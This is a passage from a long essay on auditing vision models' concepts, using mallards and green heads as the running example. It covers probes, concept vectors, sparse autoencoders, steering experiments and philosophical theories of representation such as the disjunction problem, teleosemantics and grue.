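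Mollema thinks that Sterkenburg goes too far because an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate kinds. He also thinks that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is too broad, since almost any mental process that resembles clustering would make the claim true. Both criticisms seem fair. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* claims more modestly that algorithms construct clusters and someone else has to identify them with kinds. Watson himself says that other methods must corroborate a cluster, for example by checking whether patients in different clusters survive for different lengths of time. If a model's embeddings of ducks fall into neat groups, the auditor likewise needs evidence from outside the embeddings, such as DNA or breeding records, to tell whether those groups are species, sexes or something else.

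## Finding the concept inside the model and intervening on it

Finding neat groups in a model's activations doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses when it answers "mallard". To find out, an auditor looks for a variable inside the model that seems to stand for the species, changes it, and checks whether the answers change. The auditor can repeat the model's mistake if nearly all the mallards in the photographs used for the search are green-headed males, because the variable may then stand for green heads instead of the species.

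### How researchers obtain a candidate

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. The flat boundary described earlier, between the activations for photographs with and without mallards, is a probe, and researchers usually fit it by logistic regression. For activations *a*, the probe classifies a photograph as "mallard" when *v* · *a* + *b* is above zero, and the weights *v* form the "mallard" direction.

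Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and used it to measure how sensitive a model's answers are to a concept. To study stripes in a zebra classifier, they computed the CAV by comparing photographs of striped things with random photographs. They then checked, for each zebra photograph, whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the "zebra" score. The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

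Any two sets of photographs yield some direction, even if they have nothing to do with a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This excludes directions that arise by chance, but a direction for green heads would pass, because green-headed mallards differ from random photographs in the same way every time. A CAV also depends heavily on the pictures used to build it. When Kim and colleagues ranked photographs of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

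A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on a version of CLIP that divides each picture into patches and computes 768 activations for each patch. Their SAE turns these into 24,576 features *f* and a reconstruction *â*:

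*f* = ReLU(*W*₁(*a* − *c*) + *b*)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on 100 million patches from ImageNet adjusts the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offsets *b* and *c* to reduce

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. Each feature has its own direction, a column of *W*₂, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's value.

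Someone still has to name the features, usually by looking at the pictures that activate them most, and can mistake a proxy for the concept when doing so. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. In an SAE for DINOv2, they found a feature that also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. An auditor who finds that a feature's top 20 pictures all show mallard drakes should test it on mallard hens and shovelers before calling it "mallard".

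### How a proxy gets into the direction

A toy case shows how much the choice of photographs matters. Suppose that a model represents species along a direction *s* and green heads along a direction *h*, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring everything else in the picture, a duck's activations are

*a* = *m* *s* + *g* *h*

where *m* is 1 for a mallard and 0 for any other duck, and *g* is 1 for a green head and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to find a "mallard" direction is to subtract the average activations of the other ducks from the average activations of the mallards. The two averages are

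mallards: *s* + P(green | mallard) *h*

other ducks: P(green | other) *h*

The difference in means is therefore

*d* = *s* + [P(green | mallard) − P(green | other)] *h*

If δ is the number in brackets, the cosine of the angle between *d* and the species direction is 1/√(1 + δ²). A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same.

| Photographs | δ | Cosine with the species direction |
|---|---|---|
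| Mallards are all green-headed drakes; no other duck has a green head | 1 | 0.71 |
| Half the mallards are hens; no other duck has a green head | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Green heads are equally common among mallards and other ducks | 0 | 1 |

If all the mallard examples are drakes, *d* lies exactly halfway between "mallard" and "green head". If the auditor then sets the threshold midway between the two averages, a mallard hen and a drake shoveler both score exactly at the threshold, so the probe can't classify either. If half the mallard examples are hens, the probe accepts the mallard hen and rejects the shoveler.

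This result depends on the two properties affecting the activations equally. A green head is conspicuous, so it may move the activations further than species does. If it moves them three times as far, the cosine in the half-hen collection falls from 0.89 to 0.55, and the probe rejects the hen and accepts the shoveler, even though half the mallards in the collection were hens.

The formula also suggests fixing this by choosing photographs that make δ zero. Delzer and Bender similarly advise taking all the examples from one class when looking for the direction of a proxy. For example, comparing green-headed with brown-headed mallards cancels the species, so the head colour is left. To isolate whatever distinguishes the species in hens, we can compare mallard hens with other brown ducks, which cancels the head colour.

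A fitted boundary can separate a concept from its proxy more easily than a difference in means can. In the toy case with drakes only, the widest-margin boundary and the difference in means both give directions with a cosine of 0.71 to the species direction. Adding a single hen aligns the boundary's direction exactly with species, whereas one hen among 100 mallards leaves the difference in means at 0.71. Real activations are noisy, so one hen wouldn't be enough, but the boundary would still correct more easily. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, then got worse. With equal numbers of mallards and other ducks, the half-hen collection is slightly past that point, with a correlation of 0.58 between species and green heads.

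An SAE's sparsity penalty also favours merging the two properties. If every mallard in the SAE's training pictures has a green head and no other duck does, separate features for being a mallard and having a green head each take the value 1 on a mallard and together add 2 to the penalty's sum. A single feature along the diagonal between them reconstructs the same activations with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so it adds less.

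The model may also contain no species direction. Its activations are then *g* *h*, and the difference in means is δ*h*, a pure green-head direction. A probe along this direction is 100% accurate on similar photographs if all the mallards are drakes. If half the mallards are hens, and there are as many other ducks as mallards, the probe scores 75% because it accepts the drakes and rejects both the hens and the other ducks. An auditor could easily mistake this score for evidence of a weak species concept.

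### Probes that learned something else

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far real probes depend on such correlated properties. Using a ResNet-50, they trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object, with 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't. They then trained a second probe to recognise pictures that the first had wrongly accepted as containing the object, so the second "horse" probe never received a picture of a horse. On average, the second probes still detected the actual objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of an object's two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with only 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which occur in similar rooms.

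Some of what the second probes learned may be reasonable. A cow that a probe mistakes for a horse has legs and a hide like a horse's, as well as the same kind of pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a property spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, and that definition covers many good cues.

Their other test, which is more specific to backgrounds, replaced the backgrounds with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. As in the Background Challenge, the pasting itself probably accounts for part of the fall. Probes that they had trained to match the object's outline did only slightly better on the pasted pictures, at 59%, so the choice of probe can't be the whole problem. The study also found an unexpected proxy in the probes for "building", which often relied on the upper corners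 of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

Probes for two correlated concepts can end up pointing in nearly the same direction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of beards and neckties, which both occur mostly on men in a collection of celebrity photographs. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that, as a consequence, moving an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair such as moustaches. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes adjusting such directions to make them closer to perpendicular. This can help when some men in the pictures have a beard but no tie. But if the only mallards pictured are drakes, "mallard" and "green head" apply to exactly the same photographs, which then provide no basis for deciding which of two perpendicular directions represents the species.

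### Checks on a probe

A probe with enough adjustable weights can succeed by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

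| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the small-network probe could have scored nearly as well by memorising. In an audit of "mallard", the tester could give each bird a random label, keep that label across all its photographs, and train the same type of probe to predict these labels.

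When a proxy is available, high selectivity does not show that a probe detects the intended concept. A probe that reads green heads from the activations does not have to memorise individual birds, so it could be very selective and still not detect the species. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, which is too generous in such cases.

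A different control task can test for a proxy that the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes trained on internal states recorded while a language model reasons step by step. The probes predict which states will help the model reach the right answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 comparisons at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

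For mallards, the tester would shuffle the labels "mallard" and "other" among the green-headed ducks, and separately among the rest. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what head colour predicts. If the original probe does no better, there is no evidence that it detects anything beyond head colour. If all the mallards and no other ducks in the collection have green heads, shuffling changes nothing and the two probes perform equally. This is the right result, because such a collection can't show whether a probe detects mallards or green heads.

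The choice of test pictures matters as much as the control task. Holding out individual animals stops a probe from succeeding by recognising them, but the probe can still use a proxy that they share with the training animals. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) trained probes for sex on 138,363 pictures of 13 zoo polar bears. Two of the zoos had only females, so a probe could identify the sex of a new bear from its enclosure. To prevent this, the researchers held out a whole zoo. The probe scored a perfect 1.0, but that zoo had only two bears, one male and one female, and ranking them at random would give the right order half the time.

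Another check is to mask the part of the picture that should matter. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a bird's visible attributes, such as tail colour, and then use these predictions to name the species. People like these models because the attributes seem to explain the answer. The researchers masked either the relevant part of the bird or an unrelated part and measured how much the attribute prediction changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the CUB dataset, masking the relevant part changed it by 0.113 and masking an unrelated part by 0.107, a difference they put at 4.7%. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour correctly when a black patch covered the tail.

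Raman and colleagues think the model inferred the tail's colour from the head and body. An ornithologist could reasonably make the same inference, since a bird's tail has a colour even when it is hidden. But "brown tail" is a poor explanation of the model's output, because a person who reads it will assume that the model detected a brown tail. In the same study, the predictions depended less on the rest of the picture when the training set included more combinations of attributes.

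No single part of a picture is the right one for a species probe to rely on. An auditor can still mask the head, the wing patch and the water in turn. If masking a drake's head makes the "mallard" probe fail and masking any other part has no effect, its training set probably needs hens and shovelers.

### Features that cover part of a category

An SAE feature can match a category to different degrees. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and compares it with the set on which a feature, or a combination of features, is active. The paper distinguishes detection, separation and approximation.

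| Relation | What it requires | Example for "mallard" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Active on every example of the concept | A feature that is active on all ducks |
| Separation | Also inactive on every other example in the data | A feature that is active on all the mallards in the collection and nothing else in it |
| Approximation | Also inactive on new kinds of example outside the concept | A feature that also stays inactive on decoys and on ducks from other continents |

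Most claims that a feature "is" a concept are based on separation within one collection. An auditor usually needs something closer to approximation, because people will use the model on photographs unlike those in the test.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a set of jointly active features can separate a concept only if no other example lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its members. A species with distinct forms can fail this condition. If mallard drakes and hens occupy two distant regions and mottled ducks lie on the straight line between them, any set of features that are all active on both sexes will be active on the mottled ducks too. The model can still have the right category, because a later layer can add the outputs of a "drake" feature and a "hen" feature. In simulations with two-dimensional data, Zhang and colleagues raised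 the F1 score for one difficult concept from 0.41 with one feature to 0.85 with four. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so these figures are only an illustration.

A large SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, a pattern called feature splitting. A "mallard" feature might split into one for drakes and one for hens, and an auditor who found only the drake feature could wrongly report that the model's mallard concept excludes hens. The same problem can arise without a larger SAE, since *From Isolation to Entanglement* found that most features captured a single concept but concepts were generally spread over several features.

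Feature absorption makes an SAE feature for a broad category fail to activate on some members of that category. Suppose an SAE has a feature for ducks and another for mallards. If the mallard feature's direction already includes what ducks have in common, activating both features on a mallard incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating the mallard feature alone. Training may therefore produce a "duck" feature that is active on every duck except mallards. The model may still treat mallards as ducks, but suppressing the "duck" feature would be a bad test of whether it does.

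A feature may also look meaningful but reflect little of what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found seemingly interpretable features in SAEs for networks with random weights. An auditor can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and check whether it finds an equally good "mallard" feature.

### From detection to use

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect something the model never uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. This is why Freiesleben's test for representation also requires an intervention.

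Two models can learn different shortcuts from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. They took ten such patterns and had a language model edit the sentences to remove each pattern but keep the meaning. The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa relied on six. For a separate task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, they found correlated patterns, but the classifier relied on none of them. Some edits removed several patterns at once, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another.

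The TCAV score gives some evidence that the model uses a concept, not just that the concept can be detected, because it measures how the output would respond to a small change along the concept's direction. But if the direction is wrong, the score can mislead. Suppose that the model's "mallard" score in the toy case depends only on green heads. A step of length 1 along the diagonal direction, which the auditor believes to be the species, raises the "mallard" score by 0.71 times as much as the same step along the green-head direction. The TCAV score for species is then 1, the maximum, even though the model doesn't use species. *ICON decomposition* points out that, in general, a concept the model never used can appear important because it is correlated with one that the model did use.

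### Lowering "blue feathers"

Stevens and colleagues use the features of an SAE to make larger changes, in six steps:

1. Compute the features *f* for a patch, and the reconstruction *â*.
2. Record the error, *e* = *a* − *â*.
3. Change the chosen feature, which gives a new list *f*′.
4. Compute a new reconstruction *â*′ from *f*′.
5. Add the error back, so that *a*′ = *â*′ + *e*.
6. Run the rest of the model on *a* and on *a*′, and compare the outputs.

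Adding the error back ensures that details the SAE failed to capture stay the same. If the auditor changes only feature *i*, by an amount Δ, everything else cancels and

*a*′ = *a* + Δ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's direction. The intervention therefore moves the activations along one line, and its meaning depends on what that line stands for. If the SAE has merged "mallard" with "green head", turning the feature down removes both.

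Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output to identify the 200 bird species in CUB, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. It correctly labelled a picture of a blue jay. They then selected the bird's wing, found a feature that was active on blue feathers in other pictures, and lowered its activation. The classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the same family without the blue plumage. In other examples, lowering a "yellow feathers" feature changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and lowering a feature for a black necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

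These changes show that the classifier used blue as a cue. If only blue had mattered, nothing would have favored another bird of similar build as the new answer. The evidence for the bird's shape and pattern apparently remained and still affected the classification.

The experiment doesn't show that the classifier treats blue as the criterion for being a blue jay. A field guide would lead a reader to the same conclusion, because a bird that looks like a jay but has no blue on it is more likely to be a different species. The classifier also had to choose one of 200 names, with no option for a blue jay with faded feathers.

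Suppressing a cue can't settle whether a model's concept tracks the intended kind or a correlated surface property. Consider two invented mallard classifiers. Both start from a score of −2 and output "mallard" if the total is above zero. Classifier A adds 3 for a green head and 4 for a mallard's wing patch, and subtracts 4 for a shoveler's enormous bill. Classifier B adds 3 for a green head and uses no other features.

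| Picture | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mallard drake with its wing patch hidden | +1 | +1 |
| The same picture with the green-head feature set to zero | −2 | −2 |
| Mallard hen with her wing patch showing | +2 | −2 |
| Drake shoveler | −3 | +1 |

The intervention has the same effect on A and B. Only the hen and the shoveler show that A uses the green head as one cue among several, while B has learned "green-headed duck".

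The researchers chose the bird examples by hand and don't report how often such an intervention fails or what happens when they lower an unrelated feature by the same amount. They did find a sign of precision in a different task, in which a model labels each part of a scene. Suppressing DINOv2's "sand" feature across a whole picture changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" but barely changed the other labels.

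### Steering gorillas towards the other sex

Nolting and colleagues' main study, from September 2026, has better controls. Conservationists follow individual gorillas with automatic cameras and use re-identification models to match new pictures to known animals. The researchers asked whether a model trained only to tell individuals apart also represents sex and age. Their collection has 45,232 images of 132 western lowland gorillas, and primatologists labelled each animal's identity, age and sex. The model was DINOv3, which the researchers had trained further to place pictures of the same gorilla close together and pictures of different gorillas far apart. This training used no sex labels.

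The researchers trained a sex probe on 46 adult and maturing gorillas and tested it on 21 others that were in neither the probe's training data nor the re-identification training data. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, which is the chance that a random picture of a male scores higher than a random picture of a female. Guessing would give 0.5. A probe for age reached 0.89. Using the difference in means for sex reached only 0.77, which fits the toy case, where averaging keeps every property that differs between the groups. The study doesn't establish which properties were responsible, however. The sex probe still worked well when trained on one picture of each gorilla, so it didn't need many pictures of the same animal.

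DINOv3 had represented sex about equally well before the extra training, but the training changed the direction that represented it. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last.

To test whether the model uses the sex direction, the researchers added it to the activations at an intermediate layer, or subtracted it, and let the rest of the network run as usual:

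*a*′ = *a* ± α*t*

Here *t* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. They then looked up the five most similar pictures of other gorillas and treated the animal that appeared most often among them as the model's answer. With α = 16, 24% of the answers switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Pushing equally hard in random directions switched fewer than 4% of them.

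A strong push can scramble the activations so badly that the answer is uninformative. To check for this, the researchers measured the distance from each unaltered picture's final embedding to its nearest neighbour and used the 99th percentile as a cutoff. They counted an altered picture as degraded if its embedding was farther than the cutoff from every unaltered one. Fewer than 1% were degraded at α = 16, but nearly all were at α = 64, so the larger number of switches at that strength is not evidence about sex.

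The age probe was almost as accurate as the sex probe, but steering along its direction had a substantial effect only at strengths that also degraded many embeddings. The evidence for the two concepts would have seemed equally good from the probes alone.

The sex result is good evidence that the direction affects which gorillas the model represents as similar, but weaker evidence that sex affects identification in the field. Before each search, the researchers removed all other pictures of the same gorilla, because these cluster so tightly that steering would otherwise have had no effect. Those pictures are present in ordinary use. The random directions are also a weak control, since most random directions in a 768-dimensional space have little to do with how gorillas differ. A stronger control would divide the same gorillas into two arbitrary groups, train a probe to tell the groups apart,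 and steer along that probe's direction.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents sex itself. When the researchers ranked the gorillas by probe score, silverbacks (mature males with silver hair) were at one end and adult females at the other. Blackbacks, which are still-maturing males, fell mostly in between. Nolting and colleagues point out that people also struggle to tell blackbacks from females. That makes the errors understandable, but blackbacks are still male, and a direction for "looks like a silverback" would produce the same ranking and steering results.

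The researchers also made heat maps showing which parts of the pictures contributed to the probe's answers. The maps mostly highlighted faces and body regions that differ between the sexes. However, in pictures of females nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant as well. A nursing infant is excellent evidence that a gorilla is female, but the cue is missing for females without young, and it could mislead the model if an infant sat beside a male.

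Nolting and colleagues rightly call this only a potential shortcut. A heat map isn't an intervention, and they warn that their maps tend to look alike from picture to picture for technical reasons. To test the shortcut, someone could edit the infants out of some pictures and add them to pictures of males, then measure how the probe's scores change. A simpler test would be to compare the probe's accuracy on females with and without infants.

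### An intervention for mallards

An auditor can use steering to test whether a model has one variable for the species or only separate ones for its forms, such as drakes and hens. The auditor first computes a direction by comparing mallard drakes with shoveler drakes, keeping green heads equally common in both groups so that they can't explain the result. The auditor then adds this direction to the activations for gadwall hens, which weren't used to compute it. If the model begins to call them mallards, and a control direction of the same length has no such effect, then part of what distinguishes mallard drakes from shoveler drakes also counts towards "mallard" in hens. The auditor should repeat the test with other comparison ducks, because the direction includes everything that separates mallards from shovelers, such as the mallard's smaller bill.

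If the direction works on drakes but not on hens, the model may still have the right category. It could represent the two sexes separately and combine them in a later layer. In BioCLIP 2, differences between the sexes are nearly orthogonal to differences between species, which shows that a model can keep the sexes distinct without confusing species. The auditor would then compute a second direction by contrasting mallard hens with other brown ducks, and check that pushing along either direction gives the same answer.

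An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. If the auditor removes a "green head" direction and the model still answers "mallard", the model may not need head colour, or it may have a second copy of the information in another direction or recover it in a later layer. Recolouring the head in the photograph removes the cue before any copies can form. If the model still answers "mallard" after that edit too, the auditor has much stronger evidence that it can recognise the drake without its green head.

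## Telling a mistake from a different concept

Suppose an auditor has found the variable that a model uses when it answers "mallard". It is active on 57 of 60 mallards, but also on 18 of 60 female green-winged teal, which are smaller brown ducks of the same genus. These counts are consistent with the model having the concept "mallard" and misapplying it to some teal, but also with it having the concept "mallard or teal-like duck" and applying it correctly.

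Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. Jerry Fodor presented the best-known version in 1984, as an objection to theories in which a thought is about whatever causes it. In the simplest such theory, nobody could ever make a mistake. If a fox in poor light makes someone think "dog", then foxes in poor light are one cause of that thought, so the thought is about dogs or foxes in poor light, and it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews attempts to find a principled reason for excluding such foxes from what the thought is about.

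An auditor with a written specification knows that the teal answers are wrong for the survey, but the specification doesn't show why they occur. Clearer photographs may be enough to fix the errors if the model is misapplying the right concept, but they won't be enough if its category includes some teal.

### When learning ends

In the 1980s Fred Dretske proposed that a learning period determines what a mental state is about. For example, a teacher trains the learner on clear cases of dogs until the state acquires the function of indicating dogs. If anything else triggers the state afterwards, the learner has made a mistake. On this account, the model's responses to teal are mistakes, provided that training taught it to respond to mallards and nothing else.

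Fodor complained that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word. This matters less for a network, because its developers usually stop adjusting the weights on a definite day. His stronger objection applies to networks too. If someone had shown the network one of these teal just before training ended, the variable would have responded to her too, so we could equally say that the model had learned "mallard or teal-like duck". Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant the model to learn "mallard", because he wanted to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions.

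The strength of the objection depends on how many training photographs showed teal hens labelled "teal", which the auditor can count. If there were hundreds, the learning algorithm penalised the response each time it occurred, and the remaining responses look like leftover errors. If there were none, nothing in training favoured one concept over the other.

### Which response depends on which

Fodor's own answer, first published in 1987, is called asymmetric dependence. Foxes make people think "dog" only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still make people think "dog" if foxes never did. Applied to the mallard variable, the theory has three conditions. The variable means "mallard" if:

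1. it is a law that mallards activate it;
2. anything else that activates it does so only because mallards do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which response came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate because food did so earlier, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

In a network, an auditor can test for something like this dependence. Suppose the variable receives input from features for mottled brown plumage, an orange-edged bill and a blue wing patch. Mallard hens have all three, but teal hens have only the plumage. Switching off the plumage feature stops the response to teal hens and leaves most of the response to mallard hens. Switching off all three features stops both responses. The response to teal therefore depends on the response to mallards, which favours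 interpreting the variable as "mallard". If teal activated the variable through a separate feature, such as one for their green wing patch, the auditor could stop either response without stopping the other, which would favour "mallard or teal".

The most damaging objection is that the network responds to birds only through their appearance. If every mallard changed its plumage, mallards would stop activating the variable, but pictures with the old look would still activate it. The response to mallards depends on the response to the look, not the reverse. Under Fodor's conditions, the variable then means "thing that looks like a mallard", which may be the surface property the auditor wants to rule out. The problem is worse if drakes and hens activate the variable through different features, because there may then be no single response on which all the others depend, and the theory would give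 the variable no meaning.

The distality problem is to explain why a thought is about a distant bird and not about the light or pixels in between. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight theories that use only probabilities and causes, and 240 hybrids of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distality problem, but none solved both.

Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999 avoids disjunctions by considering only natural kinds. On this theory, a mental term refers to the kind whose members trigger it most reliably. "Mallard or teal-like duck" isn't a natural kind, and mallards activate the variable 95% of the time, against 30% for the teal hens, so the theory seems to give the right answer. But suppose the 57 mallards that activated it were all 30 drakes and 27 of the 30 hens. If "male mallard" is also a natural kind, the variable means "male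 mallard", because drakes activate it 100% of the time, against 95% for the species as a whole. Any model that recognised drakes slightly better than hens would then have the concept "male mallard" instead of "mallard", which can't be right.

### What the frog's eye detects

Another family of theories, called teleosemantics, bases meaning on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, and a signal can have the function of indicating something even when that thing is absent. On the usual account, an item's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve earlier items of its type.

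The standard example is the frog. Cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving objects, and the frog snaps at them. These objects are often flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Philosophers disagree about whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake.

Ruth Millikan says that the frog has made a mistake in snapping at the pellet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that she considers the mechanism that uses the signal. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "frog food here". Karen Neander instead considers what the visual system can respond to. An object's food value has no effect on the frog's eye, so natural selection can't have favoured sensitivity to it. In her view, the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving", which is true of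 the pellet. Frogs can still misperceive things, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch the experimenter's hand.

Suppose the survey's software adds one to its count whenever the mallard variable is active. On Millikan's account, the developers kept this network because its counts were right when the variable coincided with mallards, so the variable means "mallard" and responding to teal is a mistake. On Neander's account, the network can respond only to visible features. If training favoured a response to mottled brown ducks of a certain build, and a teal hen fits that description, responding to it is not a mistake, though responding to dirt on the lens would be.

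Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates why Millikan's view is hard to accept. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation lets some of them detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red triggers in them means that there are no snorf about, although a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. But by the same reasoning, if a company kept a classifier that detects only green heads because green heads usually led it to mallards, the classifier would represent mallards, which is the concept the auditor doubts it has.

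The main worry about Neander's view is that it leaves too little room for error. A classifier whose training favoured a response to green heads makes no mistake when it responds to a drake shoveler, and a classifier whose training favoured a response to brown ducks in general makes no mistake when it responds to a teal hen. This is less of a drawback for an auditor, who can use Neander's account to describe what the model responds to and Millikan's to describe what has to be true for its answers to serve their function, and then compare the two.

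Manolo Martínez suggests a compromise in which the frog's signal refers to the natural kind, understood as a homeostatic property cluster, that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious go together. That would make the signal's content "fly". By the same reasoning, the variable refers to whatever explains why its cues go together, which for a varied set of photographs is the species. But if the photographs show only drakes, the explanation could equally be whatever makes a drake's plumage develop.

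Philosophers still disagree about what the frog detects. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, sides with those who think it detects prey. *How Frogs See the World* objects that philosophers have relied too much on intuition and should prefer the content that fits the best scientific explanation of the frog's behaviour. That is good advice for networks too, because an auditor can choose the reading that best predicts the model's answers to new photographs. It may also be the most we can hope for. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher recalls three colleagues with ties to Rutgers, where Fodor taught, saying that nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The philosopher thought this too gloomy, but didn't claim that anyone had solved it completely.

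### What plays the part of function in a trained model

Natural selection didn't produce the mallard classifier, so its function has to come from something else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On this proposal, the function of a set of weights is whatever it did that helped lower the loss, much as the function of an organ is whatever it did that helped animals survive.

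Judged by the loss, whether responding to a teal is a mistake depends on the training data. If the training set had no teal hens, responding to them neither raised nor lowered the loss, so it is undetermined whether the function includes them. If annotators had mislabelled many teal hens as mallards, responding to them lowered the loss, so the response is correct. By this standard, a network trained on pictures like those in ImageNet's "goldfinch" class would have the function of detecting mostly American goldfinches.

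The function might come from what the annotators meant by the labels. Annotators who wrote "mallard" usually meant the species, even when they made mistakes, so counting teal as mallards is an error whatever the photographs showed. It is also an error if the function comes from the developer's purpose and the developer wanted a survey of mallards. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that functions can come from either learning or design, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend his approach for language models because it doesn't require an evolutionary history.

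A model may contain nothing that corresponds to its developer's purpose. A developer may want a mallard detector, collect only examples of drakes, and get a detector of green heads. In an audit, it seems best to use the purpose and the labels to determine which answers are wrong, and to treat the training data and the network's present behaviour as evidence of what it learned.

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a reason to give present behaviour more weight than history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson. On most teleological theories, the copy has no beliefs because it has no history of selection or learning, although Davidson's friends couldn't tell it from him. Similarly, two networks could have identical weights even if one was trained on ducks and a random number generator produced the other. If only history counts, the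 networks may represent different things, yet they will make the same mistakes on every photograph.

### Grue ducks

An auditor might at least think of testing the teal reading. Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that there are always other rival readings. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. This evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but only the second implies that emeralds first examined after *t* are blue.

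We can do the same with ducks by defining a "tealard" as a mallard that someone photographs before 2030 or a teal that nobody photographs before then. Every mallard in today's test sets is a tealard, so no test we could run today can show that a model learned "mallard" rather than "tealard".

Goodman argued that whether a concept's definition mentions a date depends on which concepts we start with. By this argument, the date in the definition of "tealard" doesn't show that the concept is artificial. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and means blue if examined before *t*, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would think that "green" was the one with a date in it.

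Willard Van Orman Quine replied in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds* that green things resemble one another more than grue things do. People are born with a sense of similarity and use it to generalise. This sense works as well as it does because natural selection eliminated creatures whose expectations were usually wrong. Quine added that science later revises it. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo.

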